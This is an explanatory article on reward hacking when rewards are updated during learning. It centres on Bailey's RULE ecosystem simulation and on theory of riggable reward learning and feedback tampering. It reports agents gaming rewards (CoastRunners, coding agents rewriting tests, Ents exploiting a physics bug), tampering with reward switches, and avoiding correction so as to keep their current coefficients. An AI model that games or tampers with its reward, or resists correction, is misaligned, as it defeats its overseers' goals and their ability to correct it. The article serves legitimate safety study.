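# Reward hacking when policy learning, evolution and reward updating run together

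## How policy learning, evolution and reward updating work

In artificial intelligence, reward hacking means obtaining high reward in a way that doesn't serve the purpose the reward was designed for. Most work on the subject assumes that the reward stays fixed while the learner changes. Some training systems, however, revise the reward as learning goes on, and a few also maintain a population of learners in which the successful ones leave copies or offspring. In such a system, a learner's behaviour can influence the reward that shapes it, and the reward can in principle rise with no gain in anything the designers wanted. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, ran policy learning, evolution and reward updating together in a simulated ecosystem and raised this possibility.

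### Policy learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller, game player or language model, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, written π. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives the action at time t as π(z), where z is whatever internal state the agent keeps.

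Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form:

expected return = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all possible random outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

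Designers who want an agent to pursue several goals usually combine them into a weighted sum. The reward at each step is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, where each x measures one component, such as food eaten or coins picked up, and each θ is a reward coefficient that sets how much weight that component gets.

A small change in these weights can change the best policy. Suppose an agent stands on a track with one item of food a step to its left and a pile of four coins three steps to its right, and the episode ends when it reaches either. If γ is 0.9, the food coefficient is 1 and the coefficient for each coin is 0.3, going left yields 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 and going right yields 0.9³ × 4 × 0.3, or about 0.87, so the best policy is to go left. If the coin coefficient rises to 0.4 and nothing else changes, going right yields about 1.17 and becomes the best policy. The switch happens at a coin coefficient just below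 0.31. An agent that was already going right also collects a third more return after the change, even though it takes the same steps.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes this kind of trade in a model that uses software tools. The reward combined a term for correctness with four for good conduct: grounding, cost, redundancy and valid actions. This combined reward produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone. But the conduct points were often easier to earn, so the model could collect them while its correctness fell.

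### Evolution

Evolution is change in a population through inheritance, variation and differences in survival or copying, and it needs no reward. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) reviews attempts to start this process in computers, including Thomas Ray's Tierra of 1991. Ray placed one hand-written program, able to copy itself, in an empty block of memory. Copies filled the block, the operating system deleted older programs to make room, and random copying errors produced variants. Faster copiers became common even though nobody scored the programs. Parasites then appeared, which were short programs that could reproduce only with the help of longer hosts.

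An evolutionary algorithm instead scores every candidate with a formula, called a fitness function, and copies the high scorers. In the 1990s, Karl Sims used one to evolve the bodies and movements of virtual creatures together, selecting for abilities such as moving forward or following a target. Population-based training also selects on a stated score. It trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Ray thought a fitness function was a poor substitute for natural selection, because organisms under it "are not free to invent their own fitness functions".

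Selection by survival can also work against the function a designer rewards. *Computational Life* (2024) had shown that self-copying programs tend to arise from random ones without any explicit fitness landscape. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled grids with about half a million random 32-byte programs and supplied no copying mechanism. A program that evaluated a polynomial correctly raised its chance of interacting with another program from 0.3 to as much as 1. Copying could happen only in interactions, so correct arithmetic gave a program more chances to copy itself. Yet the first copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of polynomials solved fell as they took over. It recovered when a more compact copier emerged that left room for arithmetic.

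Evolution is an optimiser only in a loose sense, because a population's average fitness can fall, for instance when the success of a trait depends on how common it is. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts how population geneticists showed this after R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" had seemed to imply that populations always become better adapted. An optimiser in this loose sense is any process that repeatedly changes something in the direction of a score or of survival, whether or not the population ends up better off.

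Evolution is also slower than learning. Abrantes and colleagues describe learning as an inner loop that changes an animal's policy within its lifetime, and evolution as an outer loop that works across generations and can change the reward animals are born with. They add that because every other animal is evolving too, the reward that would best serve survival keeps changing and has no clear fixed point.

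### Reward updating

Reward updating is any process that changes the reward function or its coefficients while the policy is still learning. The mildest form changes only the weights on the reward's components. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) does this at every training step of a language model. For each subtask k, the method keeps a running average of the model's performance, μₖ, and calculates the remaining headroom, hₖ = 1 − μₖ. It makes each weight proportional to exp(hₖ/T), where the temperature T controls how sharply weight concentrates on the weakest subtask, and applies a floor so that no weight vanishes. With two subtasks at 90 and 40 percent and T = 0.5, the weaker one would get about 73 percent of the weight.

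*JudgePanel* (2026) also shifts weight towards lagging components, but only at intervals, so that the policy has time to learn from each set of weights before it changes. Its rule raises the weight of a lagging component faster than it lowers the weight of a satisfied one. Changes that compound over many steps could push a weight to zero or one, and *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) includes a mathematical analysis of when an online updating rule avoids this.

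Under the headroom rule, success at a component makes that component worth less. RULE, the updating rule in Bailey's simulation, does the opposite. A parent that has accumulated more reward from a component than it expected passes on a higher coefficient for that component. This difference in sign matters more for reward hacking than the details of the arithmetic, because a headroom rule tends to cancel its own past changes, while a rule that increases the reward for components that have already yielded a lot of it can amplify them.

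A more drastic form of updating rewrites the whole reward function. In Eureka, which the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) treats as the standard case, a language model writes the reward as computer code, reads a summary of how training went, and revises the code. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds an evolutionary algorithm on the same idea, with reward programs as the population. Each round produces 16 candidates, partly by crossing and mutating earlier ones. Every candidate gets its own training run, and a pool keeps the five best. Selection uses a task measure, such as forward speed or success rate, that the policy never observes. Across six tasks, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka averaged 1.46, on a scale where a bare success signal scores 0 and an expert's reward scores 1.

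This outer loop is slow. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that thousands of small adjustments to the policy follow each call to the language model. The reward changes only between training runs, so these systems are a borderline case of reward updating. A policy can influence the next reward only through the score and statistics it produces.

The last form applies when the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to judge outputs. A fixed reward model has weaknesses, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find them. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore retrains the reward model in the same step as the policy. The policy writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, the reward model scores them, and the scores are used to adjust the policy. A rule-based checker then picks out a correct solution, an assistant model turns it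 into a wrong one, and the reward model learns to score the correct version above the corrupted one. In a preliminary test, the checker recognised only 63 percent of all right answers, but 96 percent of the answers it accepted were right, which makes them fairly reliable examples for training the reward model. *CoRe* (2026) takes a similar approach to video generation and continually refits the reward model on the generator's current samples.

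| Process | What it changes | What signal it follows | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning | The policy | Discounted reward | Continually, within a lifetime or training run |
| Evolution | Inherited traits of a population, which may include the reward | Survival and copying; in evolutionary algorithms, a stated score | Over generations |
| Reward updating | Coefficients, reward code or a reward model | Varies: reward against expectation (RULE), headroom, a task measure, a checker's verdicts | From every training step (*Cooper*) to once per birth (RULE) or once per round of full training runs (*R2E*) |

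Reward updating is the only process in the table without a characteristic signal or speed, so a finding about one updating rule may not carry over to another.

### Three kinds of reward hacking

In the best-known example of reward hacking, the reward never changed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) used the case to show how a bonus for intermediate steps can change which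 policy is best, much as the larger coin coefficient did on the track.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy that training uses in its place. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts behaviour towards outputs that maximise the proxy but do worse on the true objective. Their examples from current systems range from padded answers and flattery to coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

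An agent might also edit the reward directly, which on the track would mean changing the coin coefficient from 0.3 to 100. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from gaming a fixed reward. They note that it is realistic, since a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. They also discuss "feedback tampering", in which the agent influences how the reward function is trained or updated. In their hypothetical example, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to design its own.

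Hijacking the reward update resembles feedback tampering but is less obvious, because the updating rule works exactly as written and the agent's ordinary behaviour drives the reward up. Suppose the coin coefficient on the track rises by 0.05 whenever the agent brings back more coins than expected. Two lucky trips to the right take it from 0.3 to 0.4. The agent now gets the most reward by always ignoring the food, and the coefficient keeps rising as long as its hauls exceed expectations. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) uses the term "riggable" for a learning process whose expected outcome the agent can shift through its choice of actions. The coefficient can keep rising this way even if the agent does not want it to or does not represent it at all.

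A coefficient can rise even when nothing has gone wrong. If the coins turned out to be nutritious, the same rule should raise their weight, and the reward record would look much the same. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of success that the updating process cannot alter, such as survival or performance on held-out tasks.

Researchers disagree about how often such loops will lead to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots, and a policy under steady pressure for reward has many chances to find them. Hong and colleagues report that updating the reward model during training reduces hacking. Bailey suggests that the demands of survival may also limit it, since time spent on one rewarded activity leaves less for others, but grants that learning could in principle hijack the updates and leaves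 the question open.

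## The RULE simulation, where all three processes run together

Bailey built RULE, short for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation, to simulate animals and other agents whose goals no observer can specify in advance. If a modeller guesses those goals and fixes them in a reward function, the agents may keep pursuing them after conditions change and the pursuit becomes fatal. Bailey put a population in that position. Its members start with a high reward for collecting coins, which don't benefit them, and the supply of coins then grows until collecting them leaves too little time to eat and breed.

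### The ecosystem

The simulation runs in Unity, a video-game engine that handles gravity, drag and collisions, and it advances in steps of 0.02 seconds. A constant light feeds the plants, which grow from seed to as much as 50 kilograms, crowd out smaller neighbours and live for at most 100 seconds. Mobile creatures called Ents eat the plants, one another, and "cakes" that they can make from otherwise inedible fruit. Everything an Ent does uses energy. If it finds no food, it burns its fat and then its lean mass, and it dies once its lean mass falls to three quarters of its peak. An Ent that escapes starvation and predators dies at the age of 200 seconds.

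Each run begins with 100 Ents and 100 plants. Ents have no sexes, but every birth needs two Ents. An Ent can become ready to breed when it has grown to three quarters of its maximum mass and stored enough energy to build a child. It gives birth when another Ent touches it. The child appears beside its mother with enough energy for about ten seconds, so it has to find food almost at once.

Inherited numbers, which Bailey calls genes, set traits such as maximum mass, lifespan and stomach size. When evolution is on, a child takes each value at random from either parent, with a little noise added. When evolution is off, the child gets an exact copy of its mother's genes.

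All Ents share a single policy, a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The network takes in what an Ent can sense through 17 lines of sight across an 80-degree arc, plus 22 readings such as speed, hunger, stored energy and the number of coins it holds. It outputs actions, including turning, pushing forward, biting and picking things up. Bailey trained the network with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The algorithm pools the experiences of all living Ents and updates the policy after every 320,000 steps of experience, which 100 Ents produce in about 64 seconds.

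The discount factor is 0.99 per step. At 50 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1 percent as much as an immediate one.

This learner could find loopholes. In an early version, Bailey made a sign error in calculating the energy used by movement, and the Ents soon learned to gain energy without eating by racing backwards in tight circles, much as the boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon.

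### Seven rewards

At every step, an Ent's reward is

R = f·θ_food + b·θ_reproduction + p·θ_pain + ΔC₁θ₁ + ΔC₂θ₂ + ΔC₃θ₃ + ΔC₄θ₄

Here f is the mass of food eaten, b is the number of offspring produced (both parents get this reward) and p is pain, which comes from collisions, bites and early death. Each ΔC is the change in the Ent's stock of one of four "currencies" that Ents can give each other: cakes, a free service such as grooming, a skill such as playing music, and coins.

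| Component | Starting coefficient | Permitted range | Change per birth under RULE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.3 or 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 0.0095 |
| Reproduction | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.005 |
| Pain | −1 | fixed | none |
| Cakes, service, skill | 0.1 each | −1 to 1 | 0.0038 |
| Coins | 0.3 | −1 to 1 | 0.0114 |

Bailey gives the food coefficient as 0.3 in the main text and 0.25 in the table of genes. The value 0.25 seems more likely, because the steps for food, coins and the other currencies are then all 3.8 percent of their starting values.

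Bailey chose the starting coefficients by trial and error, looking for a set under which the population would persist and also pursue coins. The pain coefficient stays at −1 throughout as a reference point. Multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so only the ratios between them matter. With pain fixed, a rise in all the other coefficients means that pain matters less relative to them.

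At the starting values, a founding Ent gets more reward from one coin than from filling an empty stomach. An Ent's stomach holds a fifth of its lean mass, and the founders weigh 3.75 kilograms, so filling it gives a founder a reward of about 0.2, compared with 0.3 for a coin.

### How RULE changes a coefficient

Each Ent inherits from its mother a coefficient θᵢ and a table of expectations Eᵢ(τ) for every component except pain. The table gives the total reward that an Ent of age τ should have collected from component i, with ages grouped into 20-second bins.

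1. From birth onwards, the program keeps a running total Aᵢ of the reward the Ent has earned from each component.
2. When the Ent becomes a mother, the program looks up the expectation for its age and calculates the difference, Δᵢ = Aᵢ − Eᵢ(τ).
3. If Δᵢ is positive, the coefficient θᵢ goes up by a fixed step βᵢ and the expectation Eᵢ(τ) goes up by a fixed step αᵢ. If Δᵢ is negative, both go down by the same amounts. If it is zero, neither moves.
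4. The child receives a copy of the mother's coefficients and expectations as they now stand.

A mother aged 90 seconds might have a coin coefficient of 0.3 and an inherited expectation of 1.2 for that age, the equivalent of four coins. If it has picked up five, its total is 1.5, and the coefficient rises to 0.3114. Fifty coins would have raised it by the same amount, because RULE uses only the sign of the difference. If the mother has also eaten less than expected, its food coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.2405. The changes apply to both the mother and the child, and the father's coefficients are not used. A second child therefore starts from the values the first one received, changed by one more step.

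Bailey got the starting expectations from a separate 10,000-second run, keeping the policy, genes and coefficients fixed while the expectations moved from zero until they settled.

RULE can amplify its own past changes because the total Aᵢ counts reward, not coins. A daughter that inherits a higher coin coefficient and picks up the same number of coins as its mother will have a larger total, which makes another upward step more likely. Likewise, a downward step makes another downward step more likely.

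Bailey found that this amplifier dominates if the steps are too large. Let Tᵢ be the sum of the expectations for component i over all age bins, and let nᵢ = Tᵢ/θᵢ be the number of units, such as coins, that this sum corresponds to. Whenever the step size βᵢ was at least Tᵢ/nᵢ², the coefficients always ran to their minimum or maximum. This threshold equals θᵢ/nᵢ. At that step size, raising the coefficient by one step increases the reward from nᵢ units by nᵢβᵢ = θᵢ, which is as much as collecting one more unit would add. Bailey kept every step below this threshold, so the later results are stable partly because of tuning.

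The rising expectation should restrain the coefficients, since each surplus raises the expectation that the next generation has to meet. It probably did so for food, where α is 0.62, about the reward from two and a half kilograms of food. But for coins, Bailey lists an α of only 0.00113. At that rate, the expectation would need about 265 upward steps to rise by the value of one coin, and the rise would apply to only one age bin. If that figure is right, the rising expectation barely restrained the coin coefficient, and something else must have held it down.

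### Why Bailey calls it a majority vote

Bailey attributes this to the pattern of births. RULE updates a coefficient only when an Ent becomes a mother. An Ent that pursues coins and starves childless therefore passes on nothing, however large its surplus, while one that eats well and breeds four times passes on four sets of coefficients. Bailey describes the outcome as "effectively a majority vote" on reward updates. Ents don't have equal votes, since each counts once per birth, but the average coefficient does move in the direction that most births push it.

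A change in reward also affects behaviour through the vote. The shared network does not take an Ent's own coefficients as input, so two Ents in the same situation are equally likely to chase a coin, even if one earns 0.5 for it and the other 0.1. If a daughter has a higher coin coefficient, its coins count for more in the pooled experience that trains every Ent. If 90 Ents have a coefficient of 0.1, ten have a coefficient of 0.9, and all come across coins equally often, the policy will develop roughly as if a coin were worth 0.18 to everyone.

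Bailey nevertheless saw some lineages in which mother and daughter both collected many coins, and others in which both collected few. The coefficients cannot have caused this difference directly. Location is the more likely cause, because children appear next to their mothers and coins fall in only part of the world.

In this experiment, "without evolution" therefore means only that the genes for traits such as mass and lifespan are frozen. The reward coefficients still vary, pass from mother to child and spread with the mothers who breed most, so the reward is evolving by the usual definition. Unlike in ordinary genetic evolution, the variation comes from the mother's own experience and not from random copying errors.

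### The coins challenge

To check that coins could kill Ents, Bailey first ran the simulation ten times at each of ten constant rates of coin supply, using Ents with a trained but frozen policy. Up to 30 coins every ten seconds made no difference to survival, but at 50 or more, every population died out.

The main experiment combined three switches: evolution, learning and reward updating. Reward updating can happen only while the policy is learning, so there are six combinations and not eight. Bailey ran each under three schedules:

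- a constant supply of 10 coins every ten seconds, as a control;
- a slow rise, 10 + 0.0097t, where t is the time in seconds, which reaches 107 coins after 10,000 seconds;
- a fast rise, 10 + 0.014t, which reaches 150 in the same time.

Runs lasted up to 20,000 seconds, or a hundred full lifespans, and ended early if the population went extinct. RULE would pass if populations with it survived increases in the coin supply that were fatal without it. Every population survived when the supply was constant. The table gives the results under rising supply for the three combinations without evolution. When evolution was added to RULE, outcomes depended heavily on how fast the supply rose.

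| Condition | Coin supply | Runs | Survived | Mean time of collapse | Final coin coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, fixed reward | Slow rise | 10 | 0% | 6,192 s | 0.3 (fixed) |
| Frozen policy, fixed reward | Fast rise | 10 | 0% | 5,020 s | 0.3 (fixed) |
| Learning, fixed reward | Slow rise | 10 | 0% | 9,970 s | 0.3 (fixed) |
| Learning, fixed reward | Fast rise | 10 | 0% | 7,925 s | 0.3 (fixed) |
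| Learning with RULE | Slow rise | 10 | 80% | – | 0.03 |
| Learning with RULE | Fast rise | 12 | 83% | – | 0.04 |

Learning alone delayed the Ents' extinction. Under the slow rise in coin supply, populations that kept learning lasted about 60 percent longer than those with a frozen policy. When they died out, the supply was around 107 coins every ten seconds, double the level that had always been fatal to populations with the frozen policy. They also collected more coins. Once their numbers began to fall, there were more coins for each remaining Ent, which drove the population down further.

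Bailey does not think the fixed reward made collapse inevitable. A policy of collecting fewer coins, eating and breeding more, and avoiding the −1 for early death would have earned more reward under the original coefficients. The Ents died out before discovering such a policy, and they had no second attempt.

The steep discounting probably contributed a lot to this result. Suppose an Ent has to choose between a coin within reach, worth 0.3, and a birth worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it prefers the coin whenever the birth is more than about 2.4 seconds away. With the coin coefficient reduced to 0.04, it prefers the coin only if the birth is more than six seconds away. On this reading, RULE succeeded partly by compensating for the learner's short horizon, and a learner with a longer horizon might have done better under the fixed reward. Bailey did not vary the discount factor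 in the reported experiments.

With RULE switched on, coin collection first rose with the supply, then dropped while the population held up. The surviving Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer left food or potential mates to get them. Most of the population ended up outside the area where coins fell. On average, the food coefficient finished at 0.32 and the reproduction coefficient at 0.97.

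The coin coefficient took a less direct route, branching early in the run as some lineages climbed well above 0.3 and others fell. The high lineages then died away, although small groups with higher coefficients kept appearing briefly until the end. To get from 0.3 to about 0.03, a lineage needs about 24 more downward steps than upward ones. This is surprising because coins were becoming more plentiful, which should have put most mothers above an expectation formed when coins were scarce. It suggests that the Ents who bred were mostly those who had found few coins, as Bailey proposes. The amplifier in the rule would also have sped up the fall this time. As the coefficient drops, each coin gives less reward, so the mother's total is more likely to be below expectation again.

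The coefficient stopped about three steps above zero, even though the permitted range extends to −1. Bailey takes this as a sign that the population kept as much of the coin reward as it could sustain.

Four of the 22 populations with RULE died out, some of them after their coin coefficient had fallen. Bailey attributes these extinctions to chance, which can easily wipe out a small population spread over a large area. The failures appeared only when the simulation was repeated. In the single runs of the coins challenge in Bailey's May 2024 preprint, the populations with RULE and no evolution survived at both rates. Even with ten or twelve runs per condition, the survival rate is uncertain, since eight survivors out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The difference between RULE and fixed rewards is much more certain. Eight survivors out of ten with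 RULE and none out of ten with fixed rewards would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such comparisons.

### Vitamins, poisons and dormant rewards

The only right answer in the coins challenge is to lower the coefficient, so a rule that lowered every reward over time would also pass. Bailey therefore gave the coins their own effects, which made raising the coefficient the right answer in some runs.

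A "vitamin" gives an Ent energy when picked up and makes it more likely to become ready to breed. The stronger version gives 10 units of energy, ten times what a newborn starts with, and multiplies the chance of breeding by 5. The weaker version gives 0.5 units and multiplies the chance by 1.25. All 12 populations survived, six with each version, and in all of them the coefficient rose from 0.3 to 1. In the runs that Bailey plots, this took about 4,000 seconds with the stronger vitamin and 8,000 with the weaker one. The rise requires at least 62 steps, so with the stronger vitamin there was a net upward step roughly every 65 seconds along a lineage. Bailey capped the coefficient at 1, so these runs don't show where it would have settled without a limit.

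The main result is the direction of the coefficient. The survival of these populations is only weak evidence about RULE, because they started out collecting something that was good for them and Bailey reports no comparison with a fixed reward.

The coefficient for food fell to 0.13 with the stronger vitamin and to 0.04 with the weaker one, as Ents came to live on vitamins and ate less food than their inherited expectation. Although food was still useful, it ended the weaker-vitamin runs with the same coefficient as the useless coins had under the fast rise. A coefficient under RULE therefore reflects what successful mothers have recently been doing more or less of, which is not quite the same as what is good for them. A population that has nearly stopped rewarding food might do badly if the vitamins ran out, but Bailey did not test this.

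A "poison" removes energy and makes breeding less likely. This is a harder test than useless coins, because the Ents have already been trained to collect something that now directly harms them. With the weaker poison, which takes 0.5 units of energy and halves the chance of breeding, nine of 12 populations survived the slow rise. The coefficient fell to 0.01, and the Ents learned to avoid almost all of the poison.

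In a second set of 12 poison runs under the fast rise, every population died out, after 4,988 seconds on average. The cause is unclear. Bailey's results table lists these runs as using the stronger poison, which takes 2 units of energy and cuts the chance of breeding to a tenth. But a figure caption describes a set of fast-rise runs as using the weaker poison, and the discussion attributes the extinctions to the speed of the increase. Either way, the failures show a limit of the method. Bailey describes the process as a race between harm and adaptation. The coefficient changes in small steps, one birth at a time, so a population can die out before enough births have taken place.

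The last experiment tested whether RULE could activate a dormant reward. Bailey trained a new population in a world without coins, set its coin coefficient to 0.001, and then introduced either useless coins or vitamins at the fast rate. The coefficient for useless coins stayed near zero for all 20,000 seconds. The coefficient for vitamins began to climb after one or two thousand seconds and reached its maximum at about 15,000 seconds.

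The useless coins are the more informative half of this comparison. A few Ents picked some up by chance, and a single upward step raises a coefficient twelvefold, from 0.001 to 0.0124. These finds could easily have led to a runaway if luck were enough to cause one, but no runaway occurred. Bailey describes only one run with each item, so the result shows that such a coefficient can stay low but doesn't show that it usually will.

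### Limits of the experiment

These results all come from one toy world with a single species of Ent, plants that do not evolve, and a short list of possible actions. Bailey hand-picked the starting coefficients and the number of generations over which rewards adjust, and reports no systematic test of other values. RULE can change only the weights of components the designer has already included, so an Ent cannot come to value something that has no term in the equation, a limitation Bailey acknowledges.

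The final coefficients are averaged only over populations that survived. These averages would not include a runaway increase in a population that died, which is where one would be most likely to occur.

Bailey also compares RULE only with no updating at all, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from updating the coefficients in the right direction and how much from giving selection varied coefficients to work on. The choice of control can make a large difference in experiments like this. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, studied a simpler population on a grid, whose members harvest, rest and divide and can pass learned preferences to their offspring. They counted a run as successful if the population filled 95 percent of the grid and stayed at that level for five successive checks.

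All 20 runs succeeded with inherited learning. When the offspring instead received random changes of the same overall size, two of 20 runs succeeded under one method of randomising and none under another. Wu and colleagues also ran a stricter control, which kept the amount of change in each situation the same as in real inheritance and randomised only which actions the change favoured. With this control, 18 of 20 runs succeeded, so inherited learning had only a small advantage in reaching the target, though it was still about three times as fast, at 2,290 sweeps of the grid against 7,160.

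The equivalent control for RULE would move each coefficient by its usual step at every birth, but in a random direction. It would probably not reproduce Bailey's main pattern. Random steps would scatter the coefficients, whereas the coefficient for useless coins finished between 0.03 and 0.06 in every surviving population without evolution, and the coefficient for vitamins finished at 1 in all 12. The direction of the steps evidently reflects what helps Ents to breed. The 80 percent figure does not show how many populations would have survived the coins with random steps alone.

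## The view that a self-adjusting reward will be hijacked

Under RULE, an Ent's behaviour changes its reward coefficients, and training changes the Ents' behaviour in any way that raises their reward. Bailey points out that training could therefore "hijack the adjustment of actions in order to drive a modification of rewards". If the shared policy drifted towards collecting slightly more coins than the inherited expectations, the coin coefficient would rise, and the same coins would then give more reward.

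Bailey raises this only as a possibility in principle. The case for expecting it comes mainly from theoretical work on agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. An agent of this kind that is good enough at maximising reward will steer what it learns whenever doing so increases its reward, and a learning process that people can adjust along the way can almost always be steered.

### How an agent can rig its reward

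*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, sets out the theory. An agent's history, h, is the full sequence of its actions and observations. A reward-learning process is any rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h), once the history is complete. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

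The reward function that the agent ends up with scores the agent's whole history, and V averages that score over everything that could happen. The agent can raise V by doing well at the goals it is likely to end up with, or by acting so that it ends up with an easy goal.

An agent cannot steer towards an easy goal if the learning process is uninfluenceable. This means that the correct reward function depends only on the environment, μ, and the history serves purely as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

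P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, meaning that the average reward function it produces is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far. (If two reward functions are equally likely, their average is half their sum.) Any other process is riggable.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can rig the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

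- If the parents always agree, and either answer is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Whichever parent the child asks, it finds out which of two possible worlds it is in.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because asking either parent gives an even chance of each career. The child can still influence the outcome, though. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the correct career depends on which parent the child happens to ask, so there is no fact for the child to discover.
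- If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child asks the mother and collects 10 instead of 1.

A child who can rig the answer will even give up reward to do so. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point under either reward function. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would have scored one point higher under both the banker's reward function and the doctor's. The paper proves that, for every riggable process, the reward functions it produces can be reassigned so that the best policy is certain to do worse than another policy by all of them. Under an unriggable process, the best policy never does this.

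An unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the rewards, so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to press the switch and lose on purpose.

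Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the paper proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history, as long as the set of possible environments is large enough. Take the child whose parents toss coins. An equivalent uninfluenceable process would work as follows:

- if both parents would say "banker", the correct reward is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's;
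- if both would say "doctor", it is 1.5 times the doctor's reward minus half the banker's;
- if they would disagree, it is half of each.

A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know what the father would say, and so averages the case where both parents say "banker" with the case where they disagree. The weight on banking is then (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 and the weight on medicine is (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0, which together give the banker's reward.

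This theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because the two processes have the same best policy, so the chess player still loses on purpose. The equivalence means we could describe the player's reward as a fact about the world, but a strange one that no designer had in mind.

### Applying the definitions to RULE

RULE adjusts coefficients rather than choosing between whole careers, but the same definitions apply because a reward function that gives 0.31 for a coin is a different function from one that gives 0.29. A mother that inherits an expectation equivalent to four coins passes on a higher coefficient if her policy reliably collects five, and a lower one if it reliably collects three. The expected coefficient therefore depends on the policy, which makes RULE riggable.

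It is also influenceable, because the update to a mother's coefficient depends on how many coins the mother has collected, not on any fact about the coins themselves, such as whether they contain energy. Such facts can affect the coefficients only indirectly, by changing which Ents live long enough to breed.

The inherited expectation makes RULE less riggable. If the expectation adjusted immediately to the Ents' behavior, steadily collecting many coins and steadily collecting few would each produce upward steps about as often as downward ones, so the average coefficient would be about the same under both policies. But the expectation moves only one small step per birth, so it can lag behind a policy that changes faster.

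RULE is typical in being riggable. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* concludes that a learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". Designers can avoid this only by settling in advance exactly what counts as evidence about the reward, down to what "asking" and "parent" mean, and Bailey built RULE for situations where nobody can do that.

### Feedback tampering

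Everitt and colleagues analyse the same danger as feedback tampering, which they treat as one way of tampering with a reward function. In their example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants θ_diamond to be 1 and θ_rock to be −1, but the agent starts with coefficients that mistakenly reward rocks. If it visits the user's square, the coefficients change to the intended values. Two other squares are switches that each flip one coefficient between −1 and 1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives does best by setting both coefficients to 1 and pushing everything into the goal area.

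Hijacking would be harder to recognise in RULE than in the grid. Everitt and colleagues define tampering relative to conditions under which the designer expects the reward to come out as intended. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent neither walks around the user nor steps on the switches. RULE has no such conditions for an Ent to break, because Bailey specifies no correct value for any coefficient.

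The same analysis identifies designs that avoid the problem. Each plan can be judged by the coefficients the agent has now, even if the plan would change them. This isn't enough if the agent foresees that its later self will follow different coefficients, because it then has a reason to protect the ones it has. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. But an agent that plans as though its present coefficients will always guide it has no reason to seek out the user, avoid him or touch the switches. It passes the user on its way, gets the corrected coefficients and then collects diamonds. So whether an agent gains from tampering depends on how it plans as well as on whether its actions can affect the reward.

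### The counterfactual remedy

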